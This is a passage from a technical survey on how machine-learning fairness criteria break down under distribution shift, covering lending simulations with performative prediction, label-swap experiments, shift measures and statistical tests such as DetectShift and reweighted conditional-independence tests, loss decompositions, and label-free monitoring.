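IRM failed for two possible reasons. First, its condition is weaker than sufficiency, so training can stop at a representation that satisfies the condition but violates sufficiency. Second, its penalty is based on a gradient, which quickly shrank toward zero as λ grew. Larger batches of images made the gradient estimate less noisy but not larger.

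CDANN's training was unstable. The second network must be close to optimal, or the encoder learns to exploit its errors and keeps the information that the criterion should remove. The researchers updated this network 64 times for each encoder update. More updates improved stability and performance but increased training time proportionally.

A poor result from IRM or CDANN is therefore weak evidence against sufficiency or separation. Three seeds are also too few to estimate how often an unstable method fails.

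### Loans that change the outcome

Mishler and Dalmasso's homeownership example simulates performativity, the effect of a model on the outcomes it predicts. The applicants remain the same throughout. Half belong to group 0, where 80% have a high income, and half to group 1, where 60% do. Before lenders use the model, they approve 80% of high-income and 30% of low-income applicants, regardless of group. The label records whether an applicant becomes a homeowner. Without a loan, 80% of high-income and 30% of low-income applicants do. A loan multiplies the odds by ten, raising these shares to about 98% and 81%.

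The researchers trained two predictors, each on 10,000 simulated applicants. One predicts homeownership from income alone. Once income is known, group membership adds no information about homeownership, so this predictor satisfies sufficiency before lenders use it. It predicts that high-income applicants will become homeowners and low-income applicants will not.

Lenders then become more generous to group 1 applicants with a negative prediction, perhaps as affirmative action. The simulation multiplies these applicants' odds of approval by a factor of 1 to 10,000. Mishler and Dalmasso plot the results as curves; the values below follow from their parameters.

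| Odds of approval multiplied by | Approval rate | Become homeowners | Negative predictions that are correct | Gap from group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 45% | 55% | 0 points |
| 10 | 81% | 71% | 29% | 26 points |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 81% | 19% | 36 points |

The gap between groups grows with the model's influence on lenders, and accuracy in group 1 also falls, from 78% to 64%. Yet the affected applicants are better off, since 81% of them become homeowners instead of 45%. The violation of sufficiency shows that negative predictions no longer mean the same thing in both groups, but it does not show that group 1 has been harmed.

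The other predictor makes a positive prediction whenever a random number is at least 0.5. The number is independent of income, group and homeownership, so the predictor satisfies separation but is useless. Lenders now approve more of the people in group 1 who receive a positive prediction. With the largest increase in approvals, the false positive rate in group 1 drops from 31% to 14%, and the false negative rate from 69% to 65%. Both rates stay the same in group 0. Accuracy in group 1 improves because the extra approvals make more of the random positive predictions come true.

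The paper reports that approval rates rise by at most about 60 percentage points for the income-based predictor and 32 for the random one, but its parameters imply 70 and 40. This discrepancy does not change the direction of any result.

### Fairness defined on the untreated outcome

Mishler and Dalmasso recommend criteria that replace Y with the untreated outcome, Y⁰, and do not depend on who gets a loan. Counterfactual separation requires the prediction to be independent of group among people with the same Y⁰, and counterfactual sufficiency requires Y⁰ to be independent of group among people with the same prediction.

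In the simulation, 30% of low-income applicants in each group would become homeowners without a loan, however many loans the lenders approve, so the income-based predictor always satisfies counterfactual sufficiency. The random predictor is unrelated to Y⁰ and always satisfies counterfactual separation.

In practice, a developer has to estimate Y⁰ for everyone who received a loan, usually by assuming that approved and rejected applicants with the same recorded inputs would have done equally well without a loan. Suppose lenders approve 30 of 100 low-income applicants, and 21 of the other 70 become homeowners. If the assumption holds, 30% of the whole group would have become homeowners without a loan. But if lenders favored applicants with wealthy parents, 60% of the approved applicants might have bought a home anyway, which would make the correct figure 39%. The lender's data would look the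 same in both cases. If lenders favored such applicants in only one group, a counterfactual criterion could appear to hold when it did not.

The argument also assumes that one person's loan does not affect another person's outcome. A large increase in lending could violate this by raising house prices, which would make buying harder for people without loans. The guarantee covers only changes in who gets a loan, so it does not apply if the population changes or if a recession alters what would happen without a loan.

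The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes later work on the same problem. Jin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion and proposed an algorithm to preserve fairness through successive deployments. Zezulka and Genin studied the conditions under which a model stays fair.

Another approach is to retrain the model to account for its own effects. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) simulates a lender whose decisions change applicants' credit scores. Training penalizes the squared difference between the groups' average model outputs, measured on applicants as they will be after the model is used. The researchers tried three strengths of the effect on credit scores. In each case, the rise in a new model's loss after its decisions changed the population eventually fell below 0.0001. This indicates that retraining stabilized, but a stable loss doesn't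 guarantee equal scores between the groups. Credit scores are also model inputs, so the shift is not a pure concept shift.

### New labels for one group

A more direct way to create concept shift is to change one group's labels and leave everyone's inputs alone. Salazar, Gama and colleagues (2024) did this with handwritten digits and pictures of clothing in *Unveiling Group-Specific Distributed Concept Drift*. They inverted the colors of some images to create a minority group, then swapped two labels within that group at certain times, so that, for example, a 0 counted as a 1 and a 1 as a 0. In the Adult income benchmark, they relabeled all non-White men as high earners at some points, and all non-White people not listed as husbands at others.

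The experiments used federated learning, in which several clients train a shared model without pooling their data. Ten clients each received ten batches of data over time, and the researchers tested every model on each new batch before training on it. They compared the usual shared model with an ideal system, the "oracle", that trains a separate model for each labeling rule, with every batch of training data correctly assigned to its rule. Fairness is the ratio of the lower group's rate to the higher group's, so 1 is ideal. In the results below, the minority group is a tenth as large as the majority.

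| Data | Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy ratio | TPR ratio | PPV ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Shared | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Digits | Oracle | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Clothing | Shared | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Clothing | Oracle | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Income | Shared | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Income | Oracle | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

For digits and clothing, the shared model is as accurate overall as the oracle but clearly less fair. Overall accuracy barely reflects the problem because the minority makes up only 9% of the data. Swapping two of ten digits affects about a fifth of the minority's images, so a fixed model that had read every digit correctly would lose 20 points of accuracy in the minority but less than 2 overall. Salazar and colleagues found the same pattern in the loss, which stayed fairly stable overall but varied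 widely in the minority. When they made the minority half the size of the majority, the overall loss also varied noticeably.

The oracle's ratios are also below 1, so changing labels explain only part of the unfairness. Having less data on the minority may explain some of the rest. The income results are too noisy to support a conclusion about separation, because the TPR ratios of 0.63 and 0.68 have standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.15.

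The experiment supports the prediction that a concept shift in one group damages separation and sufficiency. It does not test whether independence still holds, because the researchers did not report acceptance rates and kept retraining the models.

### Images with a fixed labeling rule

Other experiments keep the labeling rule fixed and change the images. *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (An, Che and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two such changes. In a subpopulation shift, the same kinds of cases occur in both domains but in different proportions. In a domain shift, the test domain contains a kind of case absent from the training data.

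Either change can affect fairness if a model is fair for some kinds of cases and unfair for others. Suppose a classifier has equal true positive rates across groups for small objects, but a gap of 30 points for large ones. The overall gap is 3 points if 10% of the objects in each group are large, and 27 points if 90% are.

An and colleagues tested whether fairness holds under domain shift on 3dshapes, a set of computer-generated images. The model had to identify an object's shape, with color as the sensitive attribute. One subpopulation shift changed the mix of small and large objects. Another reversed the link between color and shape, so that most red objects were cubes in training but not in the test domain. A model trained for equalized odds stayed accurate and fair under both. The second result is expected in theory, because reversing the link is a group-wise prevalence shift, which cannot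 change a fixed classifier's error rates. When the model was trained only on small objects and tested on large ones, it became inaccurate and unfair.

The researchers also trained models to classify gender in photographs of faces from UTKFace, with race as the sensitive attribute, and tested them on another collection, FairFace. The gap in the table is the average of the differences in true positive and true negative rates, in percentage points.

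| Training method | Accuracy, UTKFace | Accuracy, FairFace | Gap, UTKFace | Gap, FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.9% | 74.5% | 4.8 | 9.9 |
| Fairness training (Laftr) | 93.2% | 74.4% | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| Laftr with self-training | 96.6% | 83.9% | 2.2 | 9.3 |
| Laftr with balanced self-training | 96.1% | 85.5% | 2.6 | 5.7 |

Laftr, the adversarial method from *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, halved the gap on UTKFace, but the benefit almost disappeared on FairFace.

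Self-training uses unlabeled images from the test domain. The model treats its own confident predictions as labels and learns to give the same answer when an image is rotated or otherwise altered. This improved accuracy by more than nine points but barely reduced the gap, because predictions became more consistent for some groups than for others. An and colleagues' method, balanced self-training, gives more weight to combinations of gender and race for which the model makes few confident predictions, and it reduced the gap to 5.7 points. Combining another fairness method with DANN reduced the gap to 5.3 points, but accuracy was only 74.6%, so balanced self-training's main advantage is improving accuracy and fairness together.

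In a test on census data, a model trained to be fair to men and women in California became unfair in other states. Balanced self-training reduced the unfairness in most of them. Accuracy improved only slightly, partly because harmless alterations are harder to find for a census record than for a photograph.

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Domain Generalization under Covariate and Dependence Shifts*, varied the style of the images and the link between label and group, while explicitly assuming that P(Y | X,A) stays fixed. They trained models to predict age from FairFace photographs of all races except one, then tested them on the remaining race, with gender as the sensitive attribute. On their demographic-parity score, where 1 is ideal, their method averaged 0.70, compared with 0.51 for ordinary training. But the method was much less fair in some new domains than in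 others, scoring 0.94 on Black faces and 0.52 on white faces.

Several newer experiments also vary something other than the labeling rule. *Face4FairShifts* (2025) measures the covariate shift between the visual domains in its benchmark of face images. Taturyan and colleagues reweighted Adult and COMPAS to change the share of each group, which cannot alter any of the three criteria for a fixed model. Asiaee and Aryan's simulations come closer to a concept shift in one group because they change prevalence by group.

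### From constructed shifts to natural ones

Researchers choose the size of a constructed shift, so the results do not show how much real relationships change. Few natural features go from matching the label 90% of the time to matching it 10% of the time, as colour does in CMNIST, and few models would multiply an applicant's odds of getting a loan by 10,000.

The choice of data-generating process also determines which criterion works. d-CMNIST and y-CMNIST have equally large concept shifts and the same distribution of colour given the label and environment, yet they require different criteria. Someone who knows that the digit is the stable feature can use the training data to tell the two datasets apart, by checking whether P(Y | digit) or P(digit | Y) differs between environments. A developer working with chest X-rays or loan files usually does not know which feature to check. Federici and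 colleagues acknowledge that the components of the test error are hard to estimate for real datasets.

For loans, the main uncertainty is how people respond to decisions. In the simulator of *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), approved applicants become wealthier if they repay, and groups apply more or less often depending on the decisions they have seen. The paper notes that standard lending datasets contain neither repeated interactions nor changes in the lender's policy, so nobody can use them to estimate these responses. An experiment could supply the missing data, but a lender would have to use rules it expected to harm a protected group, which would be unethical and incompatible with fair-lending regulations.

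Natural shifts are realistic, but their causes are uncertain. With Laftr, the gap quadrupled from UTKFace to FairFace. An and colleagues attribute the increase to differences such as camera angles and facial expressions, assuming that both collections follow the same labeling rule. If annotators of the two collections would label the same ambiguous face differently, part of the increase would come from concept shift, and we could not tell how much from the published gaps.

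## Measures and tests that reveal a failure when test labels exist

A developer who has labeled cases from the test domain, such as a few hundred patients with known diagnoses at a new hospital, can estimate how much the test and training domains differ and in which part of the distribution. Whether the estimate reveals a fairness failure depends on which quantity the developer measures.

### A measure for each criterion

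Each fairness criterion compares rates computed within each group, so a gap is the same in the test domain as in the training domain if every group's rates are the same in both. For each criterion, there is a conditional mutual information that is zero exactly when those rates are the same.

| Criterion | Measure | Zero when every group keeps the same |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | I(Ŷ;T\|A) | acceptance rate |
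| Separation | I(Ŷ;T\|Y,A) | true and false positive rates |
| Sufficiency | I(Y;T\|Ŷ,A) | shares of positive labels among accepted and among rejected people |

The guarantee also covers nonzero gaps. If the acceptance rates of two groups differ by 5 points in training and I(Ŷ;T|A) is zero, they differ by 5 points in the test domain. Requiring the first two measures to be zero is less demanding than the conditions of Singh and colleagues, which require the feature distribution to stay the same. A change in the features that never alters a decision leaves I(Ŷ;T|A) at zero.

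The chain rule connects the three measures:

I(Ŷ,Y;T|A) = I(Ŷ;T|A) + I(Y;T|Ŷ,A) = I(Y;T|A) + I(Ŷ;T|Y,A).

The extra term, I(Y;T|A), measures how much prevalence changes within groups. None of the terms can be negative, so if the measures for independence and sufficiency are both zero, the measure for separation is zero too.

Bits can be converted into percentage points. If half of a group's cases come from each domain, Pinsker's inequality implies that the group's acceptance rate has changed by at most

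√(2 ln 2 · I) ≈ √(1.39 · I),

where I is the mutual information between Ŷ and T in that group. The same formula limits the change in the true positive rate (TPR) if I is computed only among people with positive labels.

The next table shows the measures for the one-input example, with the same number of cases from each domain. In Case 1, the label probabilities change only in group B. In Case 2, they change equally in both groups. In Case 3, group B's prevalence falls.

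| | I(Ŷ;T) | I(Ŷ;T\|Y) | I(Y;T\|Ŷ) | Criteria that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, within group B | 0 | 0.035 | 0.035 | Separation, sufficiency |
| Case 2, within each group | 0 | 0.035 | 0.035 | None |
| Case 3, within group B | 0.024 | 0 | 0.049 | Independence, sufficiency |

Every criterion with a measured value of zero still holds. In Case 3, a value of 0.024 bits means the acceptance rate can have changed by at most about 18 points, which matches the actual change. A positive value shows only that some rate has changed. In Case 2, the rates changed equally in both groups, so there is no gap between them, but the developer has to compare the groups to find that out.

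### How the usual measure errs

The usual measure of concept shift, I(Y;T|X), matches none of the three fairness criteria because it conditions on the inputs, while the criteria condition on the decision, the label, or neither. It also often leaves out the group.

In Case 1, group B has 0.035 bits of concept shift. Ignoring group membership reduces this figure to 0.010 bits when the groups are equally large and to 0.0004 bits when group B is a tenth of the population, although the groups' error rates still differ by 0.2.

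The measure can even be zero. Suppose the label probabilities move from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.9 and 0.1 in one group, and to 0.7 and 0.3 in the other. If the groups are equally large, the averages are still 0.8 and 0.2, so I(Y;T|X) is zero. But the TPRs are now 0.9 and 0.7, and the predictive values also differ by 0.2.

Conditioning on the group A as well as X fixes this problem but not all the others. For example, if the share of group B with X=1 falls from 0.5 to 0.2, a 0.3 gap in acceptance rates appears while I(Y;T|X,A) remains zero.

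The opposite error occurs in Case 2, where the concept shift is largest but there is no fairness gap. The measure also does not show which criterion is at risk. When computed without group membership, it is 0.011 bits in Case 3 and almost the same in Case 1, yet separation fails only in Case 1 and independence fails only in Case 3.

*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) adds a separate term for the attribute to Federici and colleagues' decomposition of the total shift, which distinguishes a change in the attribute from changes in the inputs and the label. But the terms are still averages over the population, so a small group can have little effect on them.

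### Estimating each part with classifiers

For a yes-or-no decision, a developer can compute the matched measures by counting. Measuring a shift in images, scores or dozens of features requires an estimator. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, present one called DetectShift, which works as follows:

1. Pool the labeled cases from both domains, record which domain each came from, and split the pool into a fitting part and an evaluation part.
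2. On the fitting part, train three classifiers to predict the domain: one from the inputs and the label, one from the inputs alone, and one from the label alone.
3. Multiply each classifier's odds that a case comes from the test domain by the ratio of training to test cases. The result estimates how much more common such a case is in the test domain.
4. Average the logarithm of this ratio over the test-domain cases in the evaluation part. This gives an estimate of the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) between the domains.

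The remaining two quantities follow by subtraction, because

KL(X,Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y|X) = KL(Y) + KL(X|Y).

This has the same form as the chain rule above. If a developer runs the method separately in each group and replaces X with the decision, then KL(X) corresponds to independence, KL(X|Y) to separation and KL(Y|X) to sufficiency. Each divergence is zero when the matching mutual information is zero, but the scales differ. In Case 1, KL(Y|X) in group B is 0.15 bits, while the mutual information is 0.035 bits, because the divergence compares the test domain with the training domain instead of with the pooled data.

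The method assumes that every combination of inputs and label in the test domain could also occur in training. Without this overlap, the true ratio is infinite for some cases. Subtracting one estimate from another also combines their errors, so the estimated KL(Y|X) can be negative, although the true value is always at least zero.

To test whether an estimate could be due to chance, Maia Polo and colleagues compare it with estimates from altered data. For most parts of the distribution they shuffle the domain labels, and for KL(X|Y) they shuffle them only among cases with the same label Y. These tests give false positives no more often than the chosen rate, such as 5%. For KL(Y|X), they fit a model of the label given the inputs, replace the labels of the test-domain cases with random draws from it, and recompute the estimate many times.

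This last test's false-alarm rate can exceed the chosen level if the fitted model is inaccurate. The excess is at most the total variation distance between the model's joint distribution of all the evaluation labels and the true one, which grows with the number of cases. Suppose everyone has a 50% chance of a positive label and the model estimates 51%. With 1,000 test-domain cases, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is about 30% instead of 5%, though the actual rate may be much lower.

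In simulations with 2,500 cases per dataset, the tests raised false alarms at about the intended rate, almost always detected large shifts, and distinguished the types of shift. With 500 cases, DetectShift found changes in P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) more often than its competitors. Every method in that comparison used the true distribution of the label given the inputs, so the comparison did not test how a poorly fitted model affects the results.

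An experiment with photographs and product reviews is more informative about fairness. It varied only the share of each class, which changes P(Y|X) but not P(X|Y). With 30,000 cases, a tenth of them used for evaluation, DetectShift detected the change in P(Y|X), which the competing tests missed, and correctly reported no change in P(X|Y). Within a demographic group, this pattern would mean that separation still holds but sufficiency may not.

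The method can also track a shift over time. In credit data on Brazilian consumers, the total shift grew from August 2019, mostly along with the shift in the inputs. From February 2020, a larger share came from the labels, which recorded whether consumers paid late in the following three months. Maia Polo and colleagues suspect that pandemic relief measures, such as longer payment terms, changed who paid late. They did not analyze demographic groups.

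### Reweighted tests of conditional independence

Schrouff and colleagues designed a test specifically for cases in which fairness fails to transfer. It starts from a causal graph and asks, for each variable, whether its distribution given its causes differs between domains. The steps for a variable U are:

1. Split the data from each domain into two parts.
2. On the first part, train a classifier to predict the domain from the causes of U.
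3. On the second part, weight each case by the inverse of the predicted probability of its own domain. This gives the causes the same distribution in both domains.
4. Compare the weighted averages of U in the two domains with a t-test.
5. Repeat the procedure on resampled data and combine the results into one p-value.

If U is an image, the test uses a summary of it, such as the output of a model that predicts the label. When the label and the group cause the inputs, one of the tests checks whether P(X|Y,A) has changed. If it hasn't, separation carries over to the test domain. When the inputs cause the label, the corresponding test checks whether P(Y|X,A) has changed, which is concept shift.

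A difference between the weighted averages shows that the conditional distribution has changed, but the distribution can also change while the averages stay equal. In Case 1, the probability of a positive label within group B falls by 0.2 among people with X=1 and rises by 0.2 among the rest. Because both kinds of people are weighted equally, the changes cancel, and the test detects the shift no more often than it raises false alarms. A separate test for each value of X would detect it.

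To check for false alarms, Schrouff and colleagues compared a dermatology dataset with itself, using 10,000 cases to fit the weights and 1,000 for the test. At a 5% threshold, 2% to 8.5% of the tests indicated a shift. The false-alarm rate varied more when they fitted the weights on fewer cases.

They then created their own shifts. In one, they removed cases until the acne patients were about ten years older on average. The tests correctly detected changes in age and acne prevalence, but no change in the images given diagnosis and demographics.

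In another, they randomly shuffled each case's labels across the 27 skin conditions. The tests found a change in prevalence for 19 conditions but no change in P(X|Y,A). After the shuffle, a case labeled as acne could show any condition, so the distribution of images given the label had changed drastically. The test did not detect this change, possibly because of the averaging that hides Case 1. The researchers still count the result as correct because they had not altered the images.

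Poor overlap between the domains weakens the test further. If the classifier can easily tell the domains apart, a few unusual cases receive very large weights and dominate the averages. Schrouff and colleagues capped the weights at 10, a limit they call arbitrary. A cap makes the result more stable but leaves the causes imperfectly balanced.

In their intensive-care data, a classifier identified the domain with 87% accuracy from demographics, medical history and thousands of treatment variables. A test for whether the label's relation to those variables differed between domains gave a p-value of 0.18. They warn that this test was probably underpowered, so the result is only weak evidence that the relation stayed the same.

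### Why rich inputs make testing hard

A conditional two-sample test checks whether Y has the same distribution in two populations among people with the same X. Lee, Cha and Kim (2024), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, prove that no such test can work for continuous variables without further assumptions. If a test keeps its false-alarm rate at or below 5% for all continuous distributions with no concept shift, it detects any given concept shift at most 5% of the time, regardless of sample size.

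No two cases have exactly the same continuous inputs, so a test can detect concept shift only by assuming that similar people have similar label probabilities. Suppose applicants with an income of $40,000 usually repay in the training domain, and applicants with $40,001 usually default in the test domain. Unless we make that assumption, a single rule that varies sharply with income could explain both observations without any shift.

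Testing the usual measure with continuous inputs always needs an extra assumption. The three matched measures don't need one when the decision is yes or no, because they condition only on the group and on the label or decision. Each of these has only a few values, so many cases match exactly and an ordinary comparison of proportions is enough.

Lee and colleagues give two ways to build a test once a developer accepts such assumptions. The first turns any test of conditional independence into a conditional two-sample test. Most independence tests assume that each case's domain is random, but developers usually fix the number of cases from each domain in advance. The method therefore chooses at random how many cases to use from each domain and discards the rest. With 1,000 cases per domain and an allowed 5% chance of running out, it keeps 1,819 of the 2,000 cases.

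The second weights the cases from one domain so that their inputs have the same distribution as in the other, then trains a classifier to predict which domain a case came from, using its input and label together. If P(Y|X) is the same in both domains, no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy after the weighting. In group B of Case 1, the best possible accuracy is 60%.

This approach requires that the same inputs be possible in both domains and that their relative frequency be estimated accurately. Very uneven frequencies can make the result unstable. The approach also splits the data, which matters in small groups. Half the cases train the classifier, and in the recommended split, four fifths of the rest estimate the weights. A group with 100 labeled cases per domain would have only 10 per domain left for the final comparison, although rotating the other 50 between weight estimation and comparison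 recovers some of the loss. *Nonparametric inference for ratios of densities* (2025) adapts a permutation test to the same problem and also uses part of the data to estimate the relative frequency of inputs.

### Splitting a performance gap into its causes

A shift can be large without affecting a model, for instance if it concerns a feature the model ignores. Decompositions therefore start from the change in performance and attribute parts of it to different shifts. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare label probabilities only on inputs that are reasonably common in both domains. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of an input in training and test, its weight in this shared distribution is proportional to

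p(x)·q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

The change in average loss is then the sum of three terms:

- the change when the inputs move from the training distribution to the shared one, with the training domain's label probabilities;
- the change when the label probabilities move from training to test values, on the shared inputs;
- the change when the inputs move from the shared distribution to the test distribution, with the test domain's label probabilities.

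The weights come from a classifier that predicts the domain from the inputs, and they cannot become extreme as inverse weights can. The method still needs overlap, because when the domains share few inputs, the middle term describes only a small part of the population.

A developer can use the method to explain a change in average loss. To explain a change in the accuracy gap between groups, the developer can apply it within each group and subtract one group's terms from the other's. For predictive value, the developer can restrict the data to accepted people and count each negative label as a loss. Changes in true positive rates are harder to explain because the set of people with positive labels itself depends on the label probabilities.

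A decomposition can also reveal changes that cancel out. In Case 3, group B's error rate is 20% in both domains. The first term is zero, the label term adds 3.7 points and the last input term subtracts 3.7. New labels made the classifier less accurate on the shared inputs, but group B now has more people with X=0, for whom the classifier is usually right.

To test the method, Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had a job, leaving education out of the inputs. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The decomposition attributed much of the drop in accuracy to a change in P(Y|X). Adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%, without any training data from there.

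Shifts in the inputs required other remedies. A model trained only on people aged 25 or younger had an accuracy of 66% in the general population. The decomposition attributed this to inputs that were rare or absent in training, and adding older people to the training data raised accuracy to 73%. In another dataset, where young people were merely overrepresented, reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

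The method also shows why matching features across domains can fail. On satellite images, Cai and colleagues compared an ordinary network with a domain-adversarial one (DANN). DANN lost less accuracy to changes in the features but more to changes in the label given the features, and it did no better overall. This fits the earlier result that equalizing feature distributions puts no limit on latent concept shift.

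In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) examine which variables are responsible for a performance gap. They divide the gap into parts due to shifts in baseline variables such as age and sex, in the other inputs, and in the label given all inputs. Within the last two parts, they score each variable by how well a shift in that variable alone would explain where performance changed. The score is a Shapley value, which averages a variable's contribution over all possible sets of other variables.

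The estimators correct for errors in the fitted models, so they come with confidence intervals. They require every test input to be possible in training, with a bounded ratio between its frequencies in the two domains. In simulations, the share of 90% confidence intervals that contained the true value approached 90% as the sample grew, but it did not for a simpler method without the correction.

In one application, a model that predicts hospital readmission had an accuracy of 70% among general patients and 53% among patients with heart failure. Most of the drop came from differences in the inputs. Nearly every variable had a significantly different average in the two populations, but only two diagnoses, both related to drugs or mental health, contributed much to that part of the drop. With 3,750 cases from each population, the intervals were too wide to show which diagnosis contributed more.

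The accuracy of a model that predicts public health insurance fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana. A change in the relation between the inputs and the label explained most of the drop. Income was by far the most important variable, possibly because the cost of living differs between the two states.

The two decompositions can give different results because they measure the effect of new label probabilities on different populations. Feng and colleagues use the test domain's inputs, while the other decomposition uses the shared inputs. In group B of Case 3, the label term is zero with their method and 3.7 points with the other. Both results are correct, but a label term of zero doesn't show that P(Y|X) stayed the same.

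### Shift or sampling error

A fairness gap can also be larger on test data than on training data when both come from the same domain. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained neural networks on the COMPAS data, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They found a larger gap on new data from the same source than on the training sample, especially when that sample was small. Some methods that penalize unfairness during training reduced this difference slightly, while others increased it, in some cases to twice its size under ordinary training.

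They define the fairness generalization error as the expected gap on a new sample minus the gap on the training sample. For independence, their upper bound on this error grows with the information the model retains about its training data, and with

1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2),

where n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes. With 1,000 people in two equal groups, the sum is 0.004. With groups of 900 and 100, it is 0.011, so the bound is 2.7 times as large if the model retains equally much information. An upper bound is not a forecast, but it shows why a small group makes overfitting more of a concern.

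A developer can separate overfitting from shift with a held-out sample, taken from the training domain but not used for training. Apart from chance, the gap differs between the training and held-out samples because of overfitting, and between the held-out sample and the test domain because of shift. Cai and colleagues likewise compare the domains only on cases that were not used to train the model.

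Chance remains a problem even with held-out data. A gap is an absolute difference, so random errors push it above zero. If a classifier accepts half of each group in the long run, samples of 100 people per group will have an average gap of 5.6 points. A TPR is estimated only from people with positive labels. If 5% of a group of 100 has a disease, the estimate uses five patients, and with a true TPR of 80%, its standard error is 18 points.

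Suppose a developer has 100 positive cases from each group in each domain and observes the TPRs of Case 1. The gap has grown by 0.20, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.37. With a sample this size, the developer can tell that separation has probably failed but can't tell by how much.

Estimates of mutual information are also biased upward. With no shift and 1,000 cases from the example, half from each domain, the estimate of I(Y;T|X) based on simple counts averages about 0.0014 bits. That is more than three times the true value of 0.0004 bits in the version of Case 1 where group B is a tenth of the population. A standard test that ignores group membership would detect the shift in that version only about one time in ten. The same test applied to the 100 cases from group B alone would detect it about half the time, despite the smaller sample.

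### Why not just measure the fairness gap?

A developer who has test labels and knows each person's group can check a criterion directly by calculating the gap between groups, so shift measures are not needed to detect a failure. For yes-or-no decisions, even the matched measures only restate the rates in another unit, and they omit the comparison between groups that distinguishes Case 1 from Case 2. A developer who relied on a shift measure alone might try to fix a fairness problem in Case 2, where none exists.

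However, the gap does not explain what went wrong. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) distinguishes several ways groups can differ, which parallel the types of shift between domains. Groups may differ in inputs, in how the label depends on the inputs, in prevalence, or in how the same condition looks.

The same TPR gap can arise in several of these ways. In Case 1, group B's TPR falls from 0.8 to 0.6 because its label probabilities, P(Y|X), change. It would also fall to 0.6 if those probabilities stayed the same and the share of group B with X=1 dropped from 50% to 27%. In that situation, new labels from group B would not improve the model's estimates of P(Y|X). In Case 1, the model's estimates for group B are wrong, and correcting them requires new labels or a better feature.

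With a single input, the developer can use the other rates to tell a change in P(Y|X,A) from a change in the inputs alone. Group B's predictive value falls to 0.6 in Case 1 but stays at 0.8 if only the inputs change. With many inputs, predictive value can also fall because the accepted people are different, so the developer needs an estimate of the shift in P(Y|X,A) or a decomposition to separate the causes. The cause matters when choosing a fix. In the employment models, a new feature, more data and reweighting each solved a different problem.

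A measured concept shift can reflect a difference in the disease or in how hospitals label it. If one hospital confirms diagnoses by biopsy and another relies on a doctor's impression, P(Y|X,A) can differ even though the disease looks the same at both. Retraining on the second hospital's labels would then teach the model that hospital's recording habits. Schrouff and colleagues point out that their tests compare label distributions and cannot assess label quality, so the developer has to find out how each hospital produced its labels before choosing a remedy.

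## Detection when test labels are missing or late

Labels often arrive long after a model makes its decisions. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the delay at 30 to 180 days in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer credit. Until the labels arrive, a developer knows only the inputs, the groups and the model's decisions in the test domain.

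### What unlabeled data cannot reveal

Independence compares acceptance rates, so a developer who knows each person's group can check it without labels. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (2024) focuses on demographic parity partly for this reason. With 1,000 people in each of two groups, the standard error of the acceptance gap is at most about 2 percentage points.

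Unlabeled data alone can't show whether separation or sufficiency holds. In the one-input example, separation fails in Case 1, where the label probabilities change only in group B, and holds in Case 2, where they change equally in both groups. But the inputs, groups and decisions have the same distribution in both cases and in the training domain, so no amount of unlabeled data can distinguish the three. Without further assumptions, group B's true positive rate (TPR) could be anything from 0, if only rejected people have positive labels, to 1, if only accepted people do.

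*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that labeled training data and unlabeled test inputs determine an arbitrary classifier's test accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible P(Y | X) in the test domain.

Solozobov illustrates the problem with 1.37 million loans from Lending Club. Four monitors tracked the model's scores, input features, uncertainty and confidence. None of them uses the labels, so when Solozobov changed the labels but not the inputs, all four showed exactly zero change in every period. When the inputs changed, a common drift index rose by up to 1.84 for the features, and many companies treat a value of 0.2 as a warning.

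Even when the inputs change, that change alone isn't enough to identify which kind of shift has occurred. Suppose the share of group B with X=1 falls from 0.5 to 0.32. A prevalence shift could explain this, as in Case 3, but so could a covariate shift that leaves the label probabilities given X at 0.8 and 0.2.

| Group B | If prevalence shifted | If only the inputs shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 0.32 | 0.32 |
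| Prevalence | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| TPR | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The other group still has a TPR of 0.80, an FPR of 0.20 and a PPV of 0.80. Separation holds and sufficiency fails under the first explanation, and the reverse is true under the second. Garg and colleagues use a similar example with two bell curves to show that the two explanations can imply different error rates. They state that the rates differ for every classifier, but the rates are equal if the classes are equally common in training and the classifier's cutoff is midway between the curves.

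### Recovering fairness under a prevalence shift

A developer who assumes that only prevalence has changed within each group can recover most of the missing information. Asiaee and Aryan do this in three steps, using labeled training data and unlabeled test data with known groups.

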